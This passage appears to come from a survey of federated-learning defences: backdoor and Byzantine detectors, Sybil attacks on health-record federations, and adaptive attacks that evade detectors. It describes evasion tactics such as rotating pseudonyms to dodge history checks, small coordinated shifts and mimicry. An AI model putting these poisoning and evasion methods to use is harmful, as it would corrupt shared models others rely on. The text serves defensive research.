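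*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) presents FedMAST, a backdoor detector that needs stable pseudonyms but no clean data on the server. FedMAST measures 22 features of each update, such as its length, direction and the share of the change in the last layers. It compares these features with those of the other updates in the round, compares them with a baseline of previously accepted updates, and checks pairs of features that normally vary together. An update that fails at least two of the three checks becomes a candidate for rejection.

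A separate test tracks each pseudonym over time. In each round, the server measures how far and in which direction the shape of the client's update deviates from what is typical, and it keeps a running average of these deviations over the client's appearances. A small deviation that always has the same sign stands out in this average, while random deviations mostly cancel.

Subramanian and colleagues measured this record's contribution by removing it. Against an attack that aligns each layer of a malicious update with the honest direction, FedMAST caught 99.7% of the malicious updates with the running average and 29.6% without it. When the server used similar measurements from the current round alone and ignored their sign, it caught 34.6%. At least for this attack, the information needed for detection was in the client's history, not in any single update.

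Across six attacks, FedMAST accepted between 0% and 7.7% of malicious updates and rejected between 4.2% and 23.8% of honest ones. When attackers are rare, most of the rejected updates can come from honest clients. In one test, one of the ten clients in each round was malicious. FedMAST accepted 3.5% of the malicious updates and rejected 16.3% of the honest ones, so about 60% of the updates it rejected came from honest clients.

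The server also repeatedly made mistakes on the same clients. Five clients sent 6.5% of the honest updates but a third of the honest updates that were rejected, and the server rejected 69% of what they sent. In a related test, the five clients rejected most often had a mix of labels much like everyone else's, so there was no obvious reason to exclude them.

FedMAST's main experiments also began with a 50-round history from a period without attacks, which a new federation would not have. Subramanian and colleagues tested it without this history against a scaling attack that started in round 1. FedMAST accepted the malicious updates in the first two rounds, which gave the backdoor a success rate of about 20%, and then rejected all 98 that followed. Against the layer-aligned attack, a version without the stored history caught only 67.5% of the malicious updates, and the backdoor's success rate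 rose from 1.2% to 5.7%. Removing the history did less damage than removing the running average.

Subramanian and colleagues also built an adaptive attack. It kept the changes to the layers that the backdoor needed, added noise elsewhere, and adjusted the update's length and direction to resemble those of honest updates. FedMAST rejected every malicious update. But the attacker did not see the server's stored history or optimise against the running average, and it never changed its pseudonym. The running-average test starts only at a pseudonym's fifth appearance, so an attacker that changed its pseudonym after every four appearances would never face it. They leave identity changes and Sybils to future work.

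### A shared history and the chance of corrupting it

Records can also improve the standard by which a server judges every client. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) keeps a history bank with one entry per client, which describes how the client last changed the normalisation layers, a small set of parameters that rescale signals inside a language model. The server measures how far each current client is from the bank's median. If the current clients form two groups, the server keeps the group closer to the median.

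This works only if most of the bank is honest. Write N for the number of entries and α for the malicious share of the population, with α below one half. Li and colleagues prove that the probability that at least half of the entries are malicious is at most

exp(−2N(1/2 − α)²)

With 50 entries, the bound is about 0.01% when 20% of clients are malicious and 37% when 40% are. The second figure is pessimistic, since the actual probability is about 7% for the 200 clients in the experiments. By default, FedLNS waits until the bank has 100 entries. With 40% malicious clients, the bound is then 14% and the actual probability is about 0.3%.

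The bound holds only if the server samples clients uniformly at random from the whole population and the set of malicious clients stays fixed from the start. Phones may instead take part whenever they are available. If 20% of them are malicious but offer to train four times as often as the others, about half of the early entries will be malicious. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the bound doesn't apply to uneven participation.

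It also assumes lasting identifiers. The bank keeps an entry for every identifier ever used, so an attacker that took part 100 times under 100 different identifiers would have 100 entries. Li and colleagues exclude Sybils, changes of identifier and attackers that imitate honest signatures.

Even when the bank has an honest majority, individual flags may still be wrong, because the theorem limits only the contamination of the reference. The main results are about the model's quality, measured by perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts text better. With 40% of clients malicious and similar data on every client, a GPT-style model reached a perplexity of 1,282 with FedLNS and 1,450 with the best of six other methods. With FedLNS and no attackers, the model reached 1,247.

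### Rounds with a malicious majority

The bank is useful because a malicious minority in the population can be a majority of the clients sampled in a round. In the experiments with FedLNS, the server sampled 20 of the 200 clients each round. If 40% of the 200 are malicious, more than half of the sampled clients are malicious in about 11.5% of rounds.

When each round samples ten clients from a large population, malicious clients form a majority (six or more) in about 0.6% of rounds if they make up 20% of the population, and in about 4.7% if they make up 30%. A robust rule that uses only the current round's updates has no guarantee in those rounds.

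*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026) handles rounds in which most of the sampled clients are malicious by also using earlier updates from clients that were not sampled. Each client sends its momentum, a running average of its gradients, and the server stores the latest one from every client. In each round, the server applies a robust aggregation rule to all the stored vectors. Suppose five of 25 clients are malicious, and the server samples three clients, two of them malicious. The rule still uses 25 vectors, 20 of them from honest clients.

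Old vectors become less accurate as the model moves, so the server gradually shrinks them. If it samples each client with probability p, the stored vector of client i becomes

mᵢ ← (1 − αp)mᵢ + α·gᵢ if the server samples the client, and (1 − αp)mᵢ if it does not

Here α sets how quickly old gradients fade. Both cases use the same shrinking factor, so the random timing of a client's appearances doesn't add unnecessary variation.

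The server must therefore recognise clients across rounds, though it doesn't need their real identities. It also needs a fixed list of clients, and the theorem requires all of them to take part in the first round. Storing the vectors for a million phones and a model with 11 million parameters would take about 44 terabytes. A client that kept changing its name would leave a vector behind each time, and each vector would count until it faded.

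Delayed momentum tolerates attackers without identifying them, but its theorem covers only a tiny malicious share of clients. In a simple case that Otsuka and colleagues work through, with a typical constant for the robust rule, that share must be below 1/(600(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of clients that take part in each round. When 10% take part, the limit is about 0.19%, so the theorem does not cover even one attacker in a federation with fewer than 540 clients.

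The experiments went much further, with 20% of the 25 clients malicious. When 10% of clients participate in each round, malicious clients outnumber honest ones in about 7% of rounds. Methods that applied a robust rule only to the current updates collapsed in the first pass through CIFAR-10, while delayed momentum with centred clipping continued to train. Delayed momentum also performed poorly when combined with some other robust rules.

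### Sybils and the right to take part

All these methods assume that the number of client names is related to the number of attackers. John Douceur argued in 2002 that it need not be, because one party can present as many identities as it likes unless an authority checks them (recounted in Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026, *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*). Ten honest hospitals outnumber nine false ones, but an attacker could add two more. Assuming an honest majority therefore means assuming that whoever admits the clients stops an attacker from adding as many as it likes.

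Fake clients may also be cheap. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) prices a fake client at $1 and a compromised genuine one at $100. In its test of a defence that limits the length of updates, adding 179 fake clients to 3,400 honest ones cost $179 and reduced accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. For a similar malicious share, compromising 170 genuine clients cost $17,000 and reduced accuracy by 3.0 points. Each fake client did less damage than a compromised one, but 1,458 fake clients cost $1,458 and reduced accuracy by 17 points. At $1 each, outnumbering 3,400 honest clients would cost $3,401.

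### An experiment with health records

Tertulino and colleagues tested what happens when Sybils become the majority. They divided 546,028 admissions from one hospital system among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a small neural network to predict deaths in hospital. The share of admissions that ended in death ranged from 0.11% to 10.5% across the simulated hospitals.

Two, five, ten or fifteen Sybils took part from round 10 of 50, making up 17%, 33%, 50% or 60% of the participants respectively. In one attack, all the Sybils sent the same random vector. In another, each Sybil added its own noise to that vector. In the third, each Sybil trained properly on 5,000 real records whose labels the attacker had reversed.

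The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that the model predicts a higher risk for a patient who died than for one who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows the AUC when ten Sybils made up half of the participants.

| Defence | Identical vectors | Vectors with strong noise | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.500 | 0.792 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | below 0.5 | 0.790 | 0.191 |
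| Krum | below 0.5 | 0.897 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.888 | failed (0.464 with only five Sybils) | 0.892 |
| Identity gate, then averaging | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all worked with five Sybils. As expected from the one-half limit, all three failed with 10 or 15 identical Sybils, even though the trimmed mean and Krum were given the number of Sybils, as far as those rules allow. Reversed labels did even more damage at 50% Sybils, because the Sybils then formed a coherent group that trained the model to rank patients in reverse.

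Noise in the Sybils' updates weakened the attack on the median because the random errors partly cancelled. It also helped Krum, which favours updates close to their neighbours, by moving the otherwise identical Sybils far apart. A tenth of the noise used in the table was enough to restore Krum's AUC to 0.893, while the median's stayed at 0.500. An attacker therefore needs to know which defence is in use.

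Norm clipping, which shortens long updates to the round's median length, reached an AUC of 0.880 against ten identical Sybils because their random vectors were far longer than honest updates. With 15 Sybils, the median length was that of a Sybil's update, and the AUC fell to 0.435. Against ten Sybils with reversed labels, whose updates were of ordinary length, the AUC was 0.202.

FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh published in 2020, doesn't assume an honest majority. The server adds up each client's updates over the rounds, so it needs pseudonyms and records. It then compares the directions of these totals and gives little weight to any client that resembles another too closely, because it assumes that Sybils share a goal and honest clients have different data. Against identical Sybils, FoolsGold kept the AUC at 0.888 even when they made up 60% of the participants.

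Strong noise made this rule penalise the hospitals instead of the Sybils. It lowered the cosine similarity of two Sybils' vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, from 1 to about 0.5. The hospitals' vectors were more similar than that because the hospitals were all learning to predict the same outcome, so FoolsGold treated them as suspected copies. With five Sybils among 15 participants, the Sybils' share of the total weight rose from about a third in round 10 to all of it by round 26. At 30% of the full noise strength, the Sybils' similarity would still be about 0.92, and FoolsGold worked normally.

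The identity gate admits updates based on the sender's credential, without examining their content. An issuer, such as a licensing board or health ministry, checks that a hospital exists and gives it a digital credential. In every round, a registry on a shared ledger accepts a fingerprint of the update only from a credentialed hospital, and the server uses only updates that match an accepted fingerprint. During training, the registry rejected all 15,785 Sybil submissions. The AUC stayed at about 0.87, close to its level without an attack, whatever the Sybils sent. When the server took the median of the admitted updates, the AUC was 0.893 with 5, 10 or 15 identical Sybils.

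Tertulino and colleagues prove that the gate excludes every client without a credential, assuming an honest issuer, secure cryptography, a reliable ledger and a server that follows the protocol. The proof concerns access control and doesn't depend on how clients behave, so the gate would also exclude an honest hospital without a credential. Ordinary digital certificates could replace the ledger and keep Sybils out with less overhead, but the consortium would have to trust whoever ran the server to enforce them.

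The gate could not stop a hospital that had a valid credential and reversed its own labels. The experimenters had the largest hospital do this, then the two largest, because averaging gives the most weight to the hospitals with the most data. With one malicious hospital, the gate followed by averaging had a mean AUC of 0.746 over three runs (0.886, 0.874 and 0.480). With two, the mean was 0.411. When the server used the median instead, the AUC was 0.894 with one malicious hospital and 0.893 with two, since the other hospitals still formed a large majority.

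The median limited the insiders' influence but did not identify them. Because the registry records who sent each admitted update, a consortium that identified an insider by other means could revoke its credential. In separate tests, a revoked hospital could not rejoin by resubmitting an old credential and needed a new one from the issuer. Tertulino and colleagues did not test insiders that colluded, planted a backdoor or exaggerated the size of their datasets.

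## Experiments with attackers who know the detector

A client with a valid credential can still study the server's detector and design updates that pass it. Many detectors score well against fixed attacks, in which malicious clients send the same kind of update whatever the server does. Those scores are weak evidence that a detector would catch an attacker who adapts, so it matters who designed each attack and what the attacker could see.

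### Detectors presented as free of prior knowledge

Han and colleagues designed CustodianFL to intervene in training only when it detects a possible attack. In the first of its two stages, the server compares the direction of each client's model with the directions of that client's previous model and the last global model. If any cosine similarity falls below a threshold, the server runs the second stage, the distance test with its cut-off at λ standard deviations above the mean.

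The main experiments used ten clients with FEMNIST data divided unevenly among them. With a similarity threshold of 0.5, the first stage correctly identified whether an attack was under way at least 93% of the time. When four of the ten clients sent random weights for 100 rounds, the second stage removed all 400 malicious models and no honest ones at λ = 0.5. CustodianFL also gives clients a cryptographic proof that the server ran the test as described, but the proof doesn't show that the test flags the right clients.

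SafeFL, the detector by Dou and colleagues, tests each client's model on 100 synthetic examples. To make them, the server takes an early global model, trains it on the examples for 15 steps, and measures how far the result is from the real global model 15 rounds later. It adjusts the examples to reduce this distance and repeats the process thousands of times. The SafeFL-CL variant groups clients by their losses on these examples and accepts the clients in the largest group.

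Dou and colleagues used 100 to 400 clients, 30% of them malicious. On most datasets, half the images with a given label went to one group of clients, so the clients' data differed moderately. SafeFL-CL classified between 94% and 100% of clients correctly against five fixed attacks or combinations of attacks, and between 94% and 97% against an adaptive attack. Other detectors' accuracy dropped more. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 85% against one of the fixed attacks to 70% against the adaptive one, the same score as a detector that never flags anyone.

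The error rates in the same table appear to be mislabeled. For one test of FLDetector, the table lists an accuracy of 70%, a false positive rate of 100% and a false negative rate of zero. But 70% of the clients were honest, so a detector that flagged every honest client could be right about at most 30% of clients. Swapping the two error columns makes these figures consistent, and it does the same for all nine detectors' figures for the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10. With the columns swapped, SafeFL-CL missed 3% of the attackers in the CIFAR-10 test and flagged 6% of the honest clients, so about 13% of the clients it flagged were honest.

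SafeFL still needs the largest cluster of updates to be honest in the first 25 or 30 rounds. The server makes its synthetic examples only once, so a mistake in those rounds would affect every later test. The adaptive attack in this comparison came from earlier research, so its designers could not have aimed it at SafeFL's synthetic examples.

*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies a server that knows neither the attack nor the number of attackers. In each round, the server applies six aggregation rules, tests the six resulting models on about 100 examples of its own, and keeps the best. The experiments used 30 clients on clothing images, CIFAR-10 and smartphone movement data. The phone data came from 30 volunteers, one per client, so the differences between clients were real. No single rule did best against every attack,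 but the hybrid had the highest average accuracy and avoided the collapses that some individual rules suffered.

This hybrid defence needs trusted data to choose a rule. Without it, the server would have to choose at random, which led to sharp drops in accuracy under some attacks. Choosing with ten trusted examples was sometimes worse than choosing at random, and increasing the number from 100 to 1,000 helped little. The candidate rules included Krum, the trimmed mean and DnC, which all take the number of attackers as an input. Yue and colleagues tried different settings for each defence and reported those with the highest test accuracy, which a server facing an unknown attack could not do. The hybrid defence selects a model and does not produce a list of malicious clients.

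### Three standard deviations among ten clients

CustodianFL's second stage applies the three-sigma rule, which is that about 99.7% of normally distributed values lie within three standard deviations of the mean. Whether the rule can work with ten clients depends on how the mean and standard deviation are calculated. Han and colleagues calculate both from all the scores in the current round, including the attackers' scores, and divide the sum of squared deviations by n − 1.

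Suppose nine clients score 0 and one scores 10. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 3.16, so the outlier lies 2.85 deviations above the mean. If it scored a million instead, it would still lie 2.85 deviations above the mean, because it raises the deviation in proportion. Among n scores, no single one can be more than

(n − 1)/√n

deviations above the mean. This limit is 2.85 for ten clients and first exceeds 3 at eleven. With λ = 3 and ten clients, CustodianFL could therefore never remove anyone.

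Several attackers are harder to flag than one because together they raise the mean and the deviation further. If k of the n clients are all to exceed the threshold, λ must be below

√((n − 1)(n − k)/(nk))

For ten clients, this gives the following limits at the values of λ that Han and colleagues tried.

| λ | Most clients the rule can flag out of ten |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 1.0 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2 |
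| 2.0 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1 |
| 3.0 | 0 |

In the test with four attackers, the server could catch all of them only if λ was below 1.16. This helps explain why 0.5 worked best and became the default. A high λ also limits detection in larger federations, since at λ = 3 the rule can flag at most nine of 100 clients.

The reported results come from λ = 0.5, so the calculation doesn't discredit them, but it does show that the theorem doesn't support them. The theorem limits false alarms on the assumption that the scores follow a single normal distribution, and six honest scores near 1 and four malicious scores near 10 don't follow one. At λ = 3 with ten clients, the limit would hold only because the server would never flag anyone.

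Tests based on the mean and standard deviation also have a well-known weakness called masking, in which one extreme score raises the threshold enough to hide moderate ones. An attacker who knows the rule could exploit this. Han and colleagues tested a version of CustodianFL meant for adaptive attackers, using 10 and 30 clients, 40% of them malicious. Accuracy stayed close to that of training without an attack, but they do not describe how the attacker used its knowledge of the detector. The work they cite for adaptive attackers is about recovering private data from gradients rather than evading a detector.

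### Why small coordinated shifts succeed

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers can do harm by making small, coordinated changes to many parameters. Early defences had assumed that a harmful update must be far from the honest ones. Attackers who controlled 20% of the machines cut a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50%, and they also planted backdoors without reducing accuracy. They did not see the honest machines' data, but estimated the normal range of variation in updates from the machines they controlled.

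Two papers published in 2020 confirmed the problem. Inner-product manipulation, by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, makes the combined update point against the honest direction without needing a large vector. Fang, Cao, Jia and Gong designed attacks against particular aggregation rules by optimising for damage. Since then, detecting crude attacks such as random weights has been poor evidence that a new detector is secure.

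The weakness comes from averaging. Honest updates differ from one another by chance, and much of this variation cancels in the average. Malicious clients that all shift their updates in the same direction do not cancel. Let σ be the standard deviation of honest updates in one parameter, z the number of deviations that the detector permits, and δ the malicious share. Under plain averaging, the attackers move the average by

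δ × z × σ

in one round, and by up to T times as much in T rounds.

Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and each shifts its update by half a standard deviation in the same direction every round. The average moves by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 standard deviations per round, about the size of the random error from the other 80 clients (0.09). After 100 rounds the shifts add up to 10 standard deviations, while the random errors add up to only about 0.9 because they partly cancel. Checking each round separately would show nothing unusual, but a long record of each client's updates might reveal the constant direction.

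The total of 10 is an upper limit because honest clients pull the model back. If the loss has curvature μ, the model stops drifting once the honest gradient balances the shift, at a distance of δzσ/μ from the best model. In this example, the distance is 0.1σ if μ = 1 and 10σ if μ = 0.01. An attacker can therefore move the model furthest in directions where the honest clients' loss is nearly flat. Large networks have many such directions, and an attacker can use them to plant a backdoor because honest data rarely contain the trigger.

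Having many parameters also helps the attacker hide, for the same geometric reason that Krum accepted the reversed gradients in ByMI's tests. If the attacker shifts the honest average by half a standard deviation in every parameter, the result is only about half as far from that average as a typical honest update is.

When clients' data differ, the permitted deviation is larger. If the variance from random sampling is s² and the variance between clients is ζ², the total spread is √(s² + ζ²). With s = 1 and ζ = 0, the attackers in the example move the average by 0.1 per round. With ζ = 2, the spread is 2.24 and the same attackers can move the average by 0.22. If honest clients used four times as many examples per update, s would fall to 0.5. The shift would then halve when ζ = 0, but fall only from 0.22 to 0.21 when ζ = 2. A client that imitates an honest one exactly doesn't need this margin,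 as the mimicry attack showed.

More heterogeneous data does not always help the attacker in practice. Yue and colleagues measured how much honest clients disagreed during local training while under attack, and used this as a rough indicator of the attack's strength. Honest clients disagreed more when the data was uneven, but on the clothing images the disagreement peaked at a moderately uneven split, not the most uneven one. The researchers suggest that attackers who rely on the honest gradients may become less effective when those gradients differ greatly.

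### Hammer and Anvil

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to explain which backdoor attacks each kind of defence can stop. They describe an attack by a single number, Δ, the distance between the average update expected from honest clients and the average expected from malicious ones.

Fenaux and colleagues call outlier detection and robust aggregation the anvil, and these defences work best when Δ is large. The hammer is a defence that repairs the model afterwards, for instance by training it further on clean data, and it works best when Δ is small. Suppose the anvil stops every attack with Δ above Δ₁ and the hammer removes every backdoor with Δ below Δ₂. If Δ₂ is less than Δ₁, an attacker can aim for a Δ between the two. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences leaves no such gap, so that Δ₂ ≥ Δ₁.

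The framework rests on informal arguments, and the conjecture is unproved. Fenaux and colleagues also claim that every anvil defence removes the backdoor once Δ is large enough. This is too broad, because robust aggregation limits the influence of a large update but need not eliminate it. Their own attack on median-of-means, a rule that averages updates in groups and takes the median of the averages, works by sending very large updates.

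Fenaux and colleagues analyse 13 defences and test seven of them on CIFAR-10. In these experiments, the attacker knows the defence and its settings, sees every honest update before sending its own, and controls up to eight of 20 clients. The researchers appear to count a defence as broken when the backdoor works on more than half of the inputs containing the trigger.

Krum failed with one malicious client, whose backdoor worked 97.3% of the time. Multi-Metrics, an outlier detector that combines three measures of distance, failed only once there were four malicious clients, when the backdoor worked 98.9% of the time. FLAME, which combines clustering with limits on update length and added noise, failed with two malicious clients, when the backdoor worked 55.6% of the time. With eight, it worked 98.3% of the time. Fenaux and colleagues also designed attacks on four newer outlier detectors, MARS,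 MASA, BART-FL and AlignIns, but left the experiments to future work. They expect those attacks to succeed because the detectors rely on similar principles. For now, the evidence that outlier detectors fail comes from Krum, Multi-Metrics and, in part, FLAME.

Their proposed defence combines an existing anvil with a hammer, which is further training on the server after each aggregation. The server uses 2,000 clean examples, a varying learning rate and a limit on the size of each gradient. When used alone, the hammer failed against one malicious client, and the backdoor worked 87.5% of the time. The table shows the results of combining the hammer with each of six anvils. "More than 8" means that the attack failed even with eight malicious clients, and the last two columns are percentages.

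| Anvil | Attackers needed without further training | Attackers needed with it | Backdoor success with it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.7 | 74.9 |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.9 | 76.0 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 35.5 | 79.6 |
| Limit on update length | 1 | 4 | 67.9 | 83.5 |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 84.7 | 79.1 |
| Repeated median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 94.3 | 81.2 |

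Three of the six combinations withstood the attack, and they also withstood it on MNIST and on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data. The improvement is large, but in one combination that Fenaux and colleagues call undefeated, the backdoor still worked on 35.5% of inputs, which is a serious fault. Backdoors from four older attacks worked on only about 3% to 4% of inputs against the same three combinations, except for one attack that reached 21.7% against the version with Krum. The protection also reduces accuracy. With eight attackers, accuracy was 80.1% with FLAME alone and 74.9% after further training.

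Fenaux and colleagues tested the combined defence with attacks they had designed for the anvil alone. They argue that an optimal attack on the anvil is also optimal against the combination, because it makes Δ as large as the anvil allows. That argument works only if Δ is all that matters. Two updates at the same distance can point in different directions, and one backdoor may survive further training better than the other. An attacker who optimised against both parts at once might do better.

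The combined defence requires an honest majority and trusted data. It is designed to protect the model, and the paper reports no detection rates. Krum keeps only one update per round, so with eight malicious clients out of 20 it discards updates from at least 11 honest clients. Multi-Metrics keeps six updates and discards those of at least six honest clients. A server that treated every discarded client as malicious would wrongly flag many honest ones, even when the backdoor failed.

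### A defence that survived its authors' attack

*MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results with far more attackers. The server groups clients with similar updates and trains a separate model for each group, without deciding which group is malicious. If the grouping is correct, the honest clients receive a model trained without any attacker's updates, even when most clients are malicious.

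Wang and colleagues designed an adaptive backdoor attack in which each malicious client tries to make its update resemble an honest one. The standard experiments had 100 clients, 60 of them malicious, with moderately uneven data. On MNIST, the backdoor worked on 0.2% of inputs, and the honest clients' model was 97.9% accurate. With 90 malicious clients, the backdoor's success rate was 0.5% and accuracy was 97.1%. On very uneven data with 60 malicious clients, the backdoor's success rate was 1.7%, but accuracy was only 68.9%, close to the 70.9% that honest clients achieved without an attack or a defence.

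Wang and colleagues varied how much weight the attacker put on the backdoor relative to avoiding detection. An attacker that put most weight on avoiding detection could enter the honest group, but its backdoor had little effect. One that put more weight on the backdoor ended up in a separate group. Testing several settings is more informative than testing one because it shows the attacker failing in two different ways. FLDetector's adaptive tests showed a similar trade-off.

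This attacker knew the grouping method and the general distribution of the data, but did not see the honest clients' updates. Each malicious client estimated what an honest update would look like by training on its own clean data. The attacker in *Hammer and Anvil* saw all the honest updates and could adjust its own until the defence accepted them. Fenaux and colleagues did not test MUDGUARD, so their results do not show whether it would withstand this kind of attacker.

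The tailored attack also covered only backdoors. For attacks that reduce overall accuracy, Wang and colleagues used existing methods, two of which other researchers had optimised against Krum and the trimmed mean. Wang and colleagues describe such attacks as already optimal, but an attack that is optimal against Krum may not be optimal against MUDGUARD, which groups clients. MUDGUARD's resistance to a tailored attack on accuracy therefore remains untested.

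A theorem in MUDGUARD states that, for normally distributed updates, a small enough distance threshold keeps attackers out of the honest group. This cannot hold for a client that copies an honest update exactly, because identical updates always belong to the same group. Wang and colleagues accept that a malicious client that behaves honestly will join the honest group and regard this as harmless, but mimicry can do harm when clients' data differ.

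| Defence | Who designed the adaptive attack | What the attacker knew | Malicious share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustodianFL | Not stated | The detector, with no further details | 40% of 10 or 30 clients | Accuracy close to that without an attack |
| SafeFL-CL | Earlier researchers | All clients' models and the aggregation rule | 30% of 100 to 400 clients | 94% to 97% of clients classified correctly |
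| Hybrid of six rules | The defence's authors | Honest updates in one version, only the attackers' own data in the other | 30% of 30 clients | Accuracy 8% to 10% lower than under other attacks |
| Three anvils with further training | The defence's authors | The defence, its settings and all honest updates | 40% of 20 clients | Backdoor success of 14% to 36% on CIFAR-10 |
| MUDGUARD | The defence's authors | The defence and the data distribution, not the honest updates | Up to 90% of 100 clients | Backdoor success of at most 0.5% on MNIST |

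Yue and colleagues designed an attack that succeeded against their own defence. It searches for a poor model close to the one that honest training would produce, then steers the server towards it. The version that did not use the honest updates also outperformed most existing attacks. One successful attack is enough to show a weakness. When authors report that their own attack failed, the result is harder to interpret, because the defence may be strong or they may have stopped looking too early.

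### What a successful attack disproves

An attack contradicts a theorem only if all the theorem's assumptions hold and the conclusion is still false. None of the experiments described here does this. Krum, for example, has a proof of convergence, yet Baruch and colleagues damaged models trained with it. They note that earlier work had already shown that Krum can converge to a model that performs badly, so the proof may be correct but guarantee less than users need.

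More often, the attack violates an assumption behind the detector's guarantee. ByMI's guarantee assumes that attackers compute both of their gradients on corrupted data, so it doesn't cover a client that sends two unrelated vectors. FLDetector's theorem covers only attackers that reverse their true gradient in every round. CustodianFL's bound assumes normally distributed scores, but attackers can change the distribution. In these cases, the theorem is still true but doesn't protect the server, which usually can't check whether the assumption holds.

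Other methods have no detection theorem. Dou and colleagues support SafeFL with experiments, as Yue and colleagues do for their hybrid. FoolsGold relies on an assumption about how Sybils behave, which the noisy Sybils violated. Adaptive tests are the main evidence for such methods, so the quality of those tests matters more.

### What a fair adaptive test must report

The attack has to target the defence as the server would run it, with every stage and the actual settings. An attack designed for a different detector, or for only one part of a combined defence, does not meet this standard. The report should say who designed the attack and whether anyone outside the defence's team tried to improve the attack.

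An evaluation should also list what the attacker could see: the method, its thresholds, the honest updates, the server's clean data and the server's past decisions. Fenaux and colleagues follow cryptographers in assuming that the attacker knows everything except a few secrets. A defence that survives such an attacker should also survive weaker ones. Yue and colleagues mention the objection that such attacks exaggerate the danger, because a real client rarely sees everyone else's updates. Testing against both stronger and weaker attackers would answer both concerns, if the results are kept separate.

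The effort put into an attack matters as much as what the attacker knows. Experimenters should report how many versions of the attack they tried and show results over a range of strengths, from harmless updates that escape detection to damaging ones that are easy to detect. They must fix the defence's settings before the attack begins, because choosing them afterwards based on test accuracy gives the server information it would not have in real use.

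An evaluation of a detector has to report the share of attackers missed and the share of honest clients flagged, the latter both during the attack and when there are no attackers. Model accuracy is not a substitute, because a server can discard most of its honest clients and still train a good model. The evaluation also has to give the actual backdoor success rate, because a label such as "undefeated" can cover any rate up to a chosen limit.

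An average over a few runs can hide occasional failures. If a defence does not fail in three independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% would take 59 runs without a failure, and the result would apply only to the attack tested.

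## Evidence from deployed systems

The attackers in the adaptive tests controlled between 30% and 90% of the clients. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that research on attacks rarely reflects how companies run federated learning. Their example is a keyboard app with a billion installations, where an attacker would need 250 million phones to control even 25% of the clients.

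### Phones and institutions

Conditions differ so much between the two kinds of federation that a detector designed for one may be useless in the other.

| | Phones and other devices | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Thousands to billions | 2 to 100 |
| Who takes part | Devices that have the app and are idle, charging and on a suitable network | Organisations bound by contract |
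| Clients per round | A small fraction, up to about 5,000 | All |
| How often a client returns | Rarely | Every round |
| Plausible malicious share | Up to 0.1% for falsified data, 0.01% for falsified updates | No general figure, but one institution in ten is already 10% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimated the percentages for phones from earlier surveys and discussions among experts, not from measurements. They expect falsifying updates directly to be expensive, because the attacker has to break into each phone. At their price of $25 per phone, compromising 0.01% of a billion phones, or 100,000 devices, would cost $2.5 million, not counting the engineers needed to keep the malicious code working. But they assume that the operator already blocks fake clients (Sybils). *Fake or Compromised?* assumes that a fake client costs $1, so 100,000 of them would cost $100,000.

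Sampling assumptions also fail on phones. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes systems at Google, Apple and Meta in which the server has little control over who takes part, because a device trains only when local conditions allow. These systems therefore cannot draw clients uniformly at random, which FedLNS's guarantee requires.

Servers in deployed systems rarely have a history of each client's behavior. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) reports that a phone running Gboard gave the server the name of its training population but nothing that identified the device or its user. The server told each phone how long to wait before checking in again, but without another way to link visits, it could not tell whether a modified phone had ignored the waiting time.

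Some privacy methods require a limited record of clients' past participation. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) studies one in which the server uses this record to choose participants so that no client contributes too often. Such a record can show when a client took part without showing what it sent.

Institutions are easier to identify and follow over time. Shejwalkar and colleagues think falsified updates are unlikely to come from institutions, because an institution would risk breaking its contract and an intruder would have to remain inside a professionally maintained system. They simulated 50 institutions, some of whose customers supplied falsified data. The attacks had no effect even with plain averaging, but every institution had the same number of customers. Tertulino and colleagues' experiment used ten hospitals of different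 sizes, and the largest did serious damage under plain averaging in one of three runs.

### What a few attackers can do

Shejwalkar and colleagues report that plain averaging is highly robust when attackers are as rare as the researchers expect. Their FEMNIST test had 34,000 clients, and the server sampled 50 of them in each of 500 rounds. When 0.01% of clients sent falsified updates, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 73.4% according to the paper's introduction, but by about two points according to its results section.

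Neither figure shows that plain averaging is safe. In this attack, a malicious client multiplies its update by an enormous number, and one such update ruins the model. With three attackers among 34,000 clients, the server has about an 89% chance of sampling at least one of them during the 500 rounds. The reported damage can still be small because each run's score is the highest accuracy the model reached, which may have come before the attack. If a deployed system sampled 5,000 clients per round and 0.01% of clients were malicious, about 39% of rounds would include at least one attacker.

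The evidence for limiting the length of each update is stronger. With that limit, the attacks reduce accuracy by at most one percentage point at the shares of malicious clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients falsifying updates, accuracy fell by less than five points. These tests cover only attacks on overall accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that clients with falsified labels can plant a backdoor despite leading defences.

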